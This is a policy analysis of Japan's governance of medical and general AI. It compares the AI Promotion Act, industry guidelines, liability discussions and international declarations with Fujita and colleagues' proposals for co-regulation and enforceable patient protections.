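The voluntary guidelines come from the Japan Digital Health Alliance (JaDHA), a group of about 100 drug companies, device makers, start-ups and technology firms. It published a guide to generative AI for health businesses in January 2024 and revised it in February 2025. In *Guide to the Utilization of Generative AI for Healthcare Providers*, Shimazu, Miura and colleagues (2024) explained that health companies handle unusually sensitive data and that unreliable information can seriously harm people. The guide's main author presented it at a Tokyo Foundation webinar in August 2024 (Kakizaki, 2024, *JaDHAガイドラインと事業者側の実態*).

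Fujita and colleagues describe two ways a private guideline can already gain some force. Under the privacy law, certain guidelines have legal effect once the authorities recognise them. Clinical guidelines don't bind doctors directly, but courts refer to them as the standard of care in malpractice cases. A JaDHA guide with either kind of backing would be more than advice, and the industry could still revise it faster than Parliament can revise a statute.

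This is a criticism of soft law on its own, but not a case for replacing it with detailed legislation. The result would resemble METI's goal-based regulation.

However, Fujita and his colleagues do not specify who would approve the guide, whether it would bind companies outside JaDHA, or what the penalty would be for ignoring it. Without these details, co-regulation could amount to little more than a voluntary guide endorsed by a ministry. They do want patient groups to help write and monitor guidelines, which could limit the industry's influence. Fujita has some experience of company oversight. His 2023 slides list him as chair of the ethics committee at MICIN, a digital health company, and as a member of Canon Medical Systems' ethics committee.

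### Must a doctor still decide?

Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners Act allows only doctors to practise medicine. In English, the Tokyo Foundation's paper states that the "positioning of AI" under this article "will no longer apply", which sounds as if the government had already decided to change the law. The Japanese wording in the 2025 report is more tentative, stating that the traditional view of how AI relates to medical practice under Article 17 will *probably* no longer hold. This prediction supports a legal review and does not mean that Article 17 itself has lapsed.

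Fujita and colleagues do not explain what should replace the traditional view. They could mean that "a tool that assists the doctor" is a poor description of software that leads the diagnosis, or they could be preparing for types E and F to be allowed. The first reading fits the rest of the report better, because a few pages later they recommend a mandatory final check by a doctor or care professional. Under that rule, the fully automatic systems in the 2020 classification would still not be allowed.

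Not everyone thought medical AI was beyond the reach of existing law. Yusuke Inoue and colleagues, in *医療ＡＩの研究開発・実践に伴う倫理的・法的・社会的課題に関する研究*, a study funded by the health ministry in fiscal 2020 and 2021, reported a majority view that AI did not immediately raise special problems compared with earlier medical devices, and warned against exaggerating how exceptional medical AI is. But they finished before ChatGPT appeared, and a general chatbot that patients consult at home fits the old device rules much less well than EndoBRAIN does.

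### The rules in 2026

The Health and Global Policy Institute's *AI 診断支援を国家戦略の柱へ* (May 2026) still presents diagnostic AI in the traditional way, as a tool to support health professionals, who make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment. Software that influences a medical judgement can count as a medical device and need approval. Privacy law applies when a hospital enters patient records into a generative AI system. Japan relies largely on guidelines for general chatbots in hospitals, and the AI Promotion Act of 2025 adds no penalties.

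Doctors' leaders want doctors to keep the final decision. Sato argues in the Japan Medical Association's report that a system with 98% accuracy would still make 20 mistakes in 1,000 judgements. That is a reason to check its judgements, but it doesn't show that a doctor would make fewer mistakes or catch those 20. The association's committee also wants independent audits, incident reports and continued monitoring after a product goes on sale, because a system's performance can get worse. Fujita and colleagues propose similar rules by extending exit regulation to medical AI, with audits for misdiagnosis and measures against bias and misuse.

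In June 2026 the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI 駆動型の健康・医療基盤への構造転換に向けた提言* called for thorough use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, across digital health care. A doctor's final approval guarantees less as an agent takes more steps between human checks.

Co-regulation has advanced a little. Another article in INNERVISION (2026) describes how JaDHA members have worked with Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute. The institute now has a guide to evaluating the safety of AI in health care. Two employees of the health start-up Ubie presented it at a Tokyo Foundation seminar in June (Inoue and Kazama, 2026, *AISI『ヘルスケア領域におけるAIセーフティ評価観点ガイド』の策定とその意義*). This collaboration brings the state and the industry closer together, but the guide still lacks the enforcement that Fujita and his colleagues found missing in 2024.

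## How does Japan's light-touch AI policy compare with what he recommends?

Japan's AI policy comes closest to Fujita's proposals on international cooperation and falls furthest short on enforcement. The AI Promotion Act, which Parliament passed in May 2025, creates no penalties and no system of co-regulation. In November 2026 the government began discussing who should be liable when AI causes harm, but it also began looking for rules to relax. Fujita does not appear to have commented publicly on the act, so this comparison is inferred from what he and his colleagues have asked for, and he might not agree with it.

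### What the act requires

The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), gives almost everyone in the country something to do:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| National government | Write a basic plan and guidelines; study cases where AI has infringed people's rights; give guidance and advice; use AI in its own offices |
| Local governments | Adopt measures suited to their areas |
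| Universities and research institutes | Try to develop AI, spread the results and train specialists |
| Businesses | Try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries; cooperate with government measures |
| Citizens | Try to understand AI better and cooperate with government measures |

Most of these are duties to make an effort. The firmest duty on businesses is to cooperate with the government, which the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* also highlights. According to the outline, the aim is for Japan to become the friendliest country in which to develop and use AI.

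A company that refuses to cooperate faces no penalty under the act. The law firm White & Case, in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, likewise found no monetary penalties. The act set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the Prime Minister chairs and every other minister joins. The headquarters can request documents from ministries and public bodies and, where it finds this particularly necessary, ask anyone else for help. The act does not let it inspect a company's model, order a product off the market or require a licence. The government must review how the act is working, but the act sets no date.

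The headquarters published guidelines under the act on 19 December 2025. Clifford Chance (2026), another law firm, describes them as voluntary and risk-based. As White & Case summarise the guidelines, everyone should match precautions to the risk, involve the people affected, manage AI throughout its life cycle and respond to risks in an "agile" way. The last item sounds like METI's model, but it seems to leave out revising goals.

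Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes Japan as the second major economy in the Asia-Pacific region to pass comprehensive AI legislation. The word "comprehensive" fairly describes whom the act covers, but gives little indication of how much it can require them to do.

### The laws that still bind AI

The absence of penalties in this act does not leave AI unregulated. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, a report from an American think tank, describes the policy as strong support for AI on top of Japan's existing laws. Several of those laws have penalties or let an injured person sue:

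- **Privacy law.** The Personal Information Protection Commission can order a company to stop mishandling personal data, and disobeying such an order is an offence.
- **Medical device law.** A company needs official clearance to sell diagnostic software that counts as a higher-risk medical device.
- **Medical practice law.** A company could not simply let a chatbot take over from doctors.
- **Copyright law.** Authors and artists can sue over infringing copies, including ones that a user made with AI.
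- **Civil liability.** Someone who negligently injures another person must pay damages. Product liability law does not require proof of negligence, but it has traditionally covered only physical goods. It could apply to a surgical robot with faulty software but probably not to a phone app.

A patient's protection depends largely on the type of product. The device regulator must approve software that reads scans before a hospital can buy it. A general chatbot usually doesn't need that approval, and a patient harmed by its bad advice about chest pain would have to prove negligence afterwards.

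### Protecting patients

Fujita and his colleagues want enforceable rules where AI puts patients at risk. A government expert panel on legal liability and relief for people harmed by AI could help. It first met on 24 November 2026. According to Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*, the panel has 12 members and may report as early as June 2027. Its chair is Joji Shishido, a legal scholar at the University of Tokyo who was also vice-chair of METI's agile governance study group, under the name George Shishido.

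The panel is preparing for AI agents that shop or book travel. If an agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel booking, current law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister for digital transformation, said he wanted to avoid "a vacuum of responsibility".

The same gap could do more damage in a hospital. If an agent that manages appointments failed to book a follow-up scan after a suspicious result, doctors might find the patient's cancer a year late. The hospital might blame the software vendor, the vendor might blame the company that trained the underlying model, and that company might cite terms of use requiring the hospital to check everything. The compulsory final check that Fujita and his colleagues recommend might not help, because doctors can check a diagnosis more easily than they can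 notice that nobody made an appointment.

The panel could adopt something like METI's 2022 liability scheme, but the panel has only just started and may limit itself to consumer purchases. It could also go further than Fujita has on compensation, because relief for victims has been on its agenda from the start. He and his colleagues thought it was too early for a collective compensation scheme for misuse of health data.

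The government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council is discussing which rules hold back AI and self-driving vehicles. It aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked it to focus on letting companies "take on new challenges".

This partly suits Fujita, who also wants the government to review old laws, but he wants the review to produce protections for patients. The council has reportedly been asked to remove obstacles. Its recommendations are due slightly before the liability panel's earliest reporting date, so the government could decide which safeguards to drop before it knows who would pay for the resulting accidents. It would be safer to consider the two reports together.

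### Is any of this co-regulation?

The AI Promotion Act does not set up co-regulation, because the state writes the guidelines and businesses only have to cooperate. It has no procedure for recognising private codes, such as the guide from the digital health industry group JaDHA, and sets no consequences for companies that ignore them.

Japan's rules for government purchasing come closer to what Fujita recommends. Before the act, Japan had AI Guidelines for Business, which officials updated in November 2024 and March 2025. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, from the American research organisation NBR, explains that the Digital Agency issued rules in May 2025 for ministries buying generative AI. Ministries must apply the guidelines' principles throughout procurement and contracting, and an advisory board collects reports of risks. Suppliers can still ignore the guidelines, but they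 may lose the government's business.

Public hospitals could similarly make compliance with JaDHA's guide a condition of their contracts. This would give Fujita part of what he wants without a new statute. It would not cover health apps that patients download themselves, since no hospital contract is involved.

### International rules

Japan has done more on international rules. In May 2023, after chairing the G7 summit in Hiroshima, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process to draw up such rules for advanced AI, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *AI Diplomacy*. By December 2023 the G7 countries had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct. In 2024 they worked out how to monitor whether developers follow the code, and Japan helped start a Friends Group for countries outside the G7. The group had 59 members in November 2025, according to a communications ministry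 briefing, *国際動向報告* (2025), and about 70 according to a later foreign ministry statement.

Those numbers show diplomatic support, not compliance. Companies follow the code voluntarily, and a country can join the Friends Group without changing its law.

The AI Promotion Act requires the government to write its guidelines in line with international norms and to take an active part in setting new ones. This is the closest match between the act and Fujita's proposals, because he also wants Japanese rules to work alongside those of other countries.

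On 9 November 2026 Takaichi joined a meeting on AI security hosted by the French government. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that she warned of cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, called international cooperation essential, and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. She also wanted countries to discuss how to support innovation while dealing with the risks.

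Japan probably signed the meeting's final document, though published accounts conflict. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, not including Japan, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) also leaves Japan out. Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026) reported that Takaichi did not sign. But the Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists those six and Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone.

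A likely explanation is that the declaration was still open to new endorsements, as the Canadian page notes. The Dutch copy, dated a day later, also has a reference to "verification" that is missing from the Canadian one, and so does the host's own version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). News reports may therefore have relied on an early list. The Japanese government does not seem to have published a statement that would settle the matter.

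The declaration would commit Japan to several things Fujita has asked for. Its signatories promise to work together against dangerous misuse of AI, including for biological weapons, as he and his colleagues requested. They also recognise that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, and promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities.

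Japanese law only partly matches that last promise. Japan has such an authority for medical devices, but for the most advanced general models, the AI Promotion Act provides only for guidance, advice and requests. The declaration doesn't close that gap. It sets no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc reported that a French safety group complained it was too weak. The United States took part in the meeting but did not sign.

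### TRIAD

Fujita's own work on international coordination is a Tokyo Foundation project called TRIAD, short for Trust-Resilience-Intelligence Across Data Governance. He is its principal investigator. The project takes its principles from Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), the diplomatic programme that Japan launched in 2019 for moving data across borders under trusted safeguards. Tokyo Foundation's *TRIAD* sets out plans at three levels:

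| Level | Partners | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Chino City, Shinshu University, the Tokyo Medical Association and Niigata Prefecture | Test exit regulation on the circulation of health data in communities |
| National and international data rules | The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and Japan's Digital Agency | Develop a common framework for DFFT |
| Medical AI | The World Health Organization (WHO) and Japan's AI Safety Institute | Propose certification for transparency, accountability and safety |

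The local pilots matter most as evidence, because Fujita has so far supported exit regulation with argument and foreign examples. A useful pilot would report how many records became available, how often auditors found misuse, and whether residents objected. It would also compare these results with those from a similar area that still relied on consent. The foundation lists policy briefs, reports, a WHO casebook and AI checklists as outputs, but its project description gives no findings from the pilots.

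The DFFT work addresses a problem that local rules can't solve. If hospitals in Japan and Germany want to study a rare disease together, each country has to accept the other's safeguards. TRIAD aims for rules that fit the European Health Data Space, the EU's system for sharing health data. But the EU law lets patients opt out of secondary use, and Fujita and his colleagues have been ambivalent about copying that right. If Japan left it out, European regulators might reasonably question sending their citizens' data to a system with weaker rights of refusal. An opt-out in Japan would probably make the international part of his plan easier.

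It is also unclear how much the framework will deal with health, if at all. The foundation calls it "healthcare-agnostic", which would normally mean it is not specific to health care.

Certification could bring Fujita's proposals closer to enforcement. A tester would assess a product against published criteria, and hospitals could refuse to buy products without a certificate. Certification would not be binding until a regulator or buyer required it. The AI Safety Institute's guide to evaluating health care AI could supply some of the criteria, but the project would still have to decide what counts as a pass, who does the testing, and when an updated model must be tested again. So far the project only plans to propose a scheme with the WHO and the institute, and neither has announced that it will certify anything.

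### Does the light touch work?

The best argument for Japan's approach starts from how little Japan has used AI. KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* summarises a 2026 review in the journal *Risk Sciences* by Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo. They describe a country with an ageing population, labour shortages in fields such as nursing, and old computer systems whose engineers are close to retirement. In that situation, leaving AI unused is itself very harmful, and a strict new law could add to the harm. Existing laws cover many harms from AI, and officials can revise a guideline in months.

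Wang and Yokoyama also explain why voluntary rules might work better in Japan than elsewhere. Japanese ministries have long steered companies through unofficial recommendations, organised business works closely with the ministries, and companies care about their reputations. A guideline can therefore influence what companies do even if it carries no penalty.

Since the act passed, personal use of generative AI has risen sharply and companies' trial use has approached international levels. This is encouraging but only weak evidence that the act is working, because the technology also improved greatly over the same period. The gap between large and small firms in using AI beyond trials has not narrowed. Wang and Yokoyama argue that promotion makes it cheaper to try AI but does not give small firms the money, technical staff or management authority to reorganise their work. In its second AI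 Basic Plan, from July 2026, the government accordingly moved towards changing how organisations work. Rural hospitals have much the same problem as small firms.

It is harder to establish whether firms follow the guidelines. Nobody seems to have published compliance figures for the AI guidelines, and trying AI is not the same as using it responsibly. Other voluntary rules in Japan have a mixed record. Some companies complied with the Corporate Governance Code only formally, and Fujita and colleagues reported that only about half of the regional record-sharing networks used the health ministry's examples for obtaining consent. Those examples were optional and meant to make the networks' work easier. If about half of the networks passed up that help, it seems optimistic to expect most companies to follow guidance that costs them money.

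The strongest objection to the policy is Wang and Yokoyama's warning that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare disasters. A company may follow a guideline for years because customers notice everyday failures, yet skip an expensive precaution against something that has never happened. Informal pressure is also likely to work less well on a foreign developer with few ties to Japanese ministries.

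Distrust is another difficulty. In the team's surveys, Japanese respondents scored among the highest on knowledge of AI but had the least confidence in their own understanding, and their reluctance was more about trust than acceptance. Enforceable protection might reduce this distrust where promotion alone may not. If so, the stricter rules Fujita wants for medicine could increase the use of AI there, though the surveys don't test this.

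Finally, Wang and Yokoyama worry that a law built around promoting AI will make later regulation harder. They are somewhat reassured by the Basic Plan, which the government revises every year and kept revising through a change of prime minister. In these revisions the government can redirect money and rewrite advice, but it would need another act of Parliament to create a fine or a power to take an unsafe product off the market.
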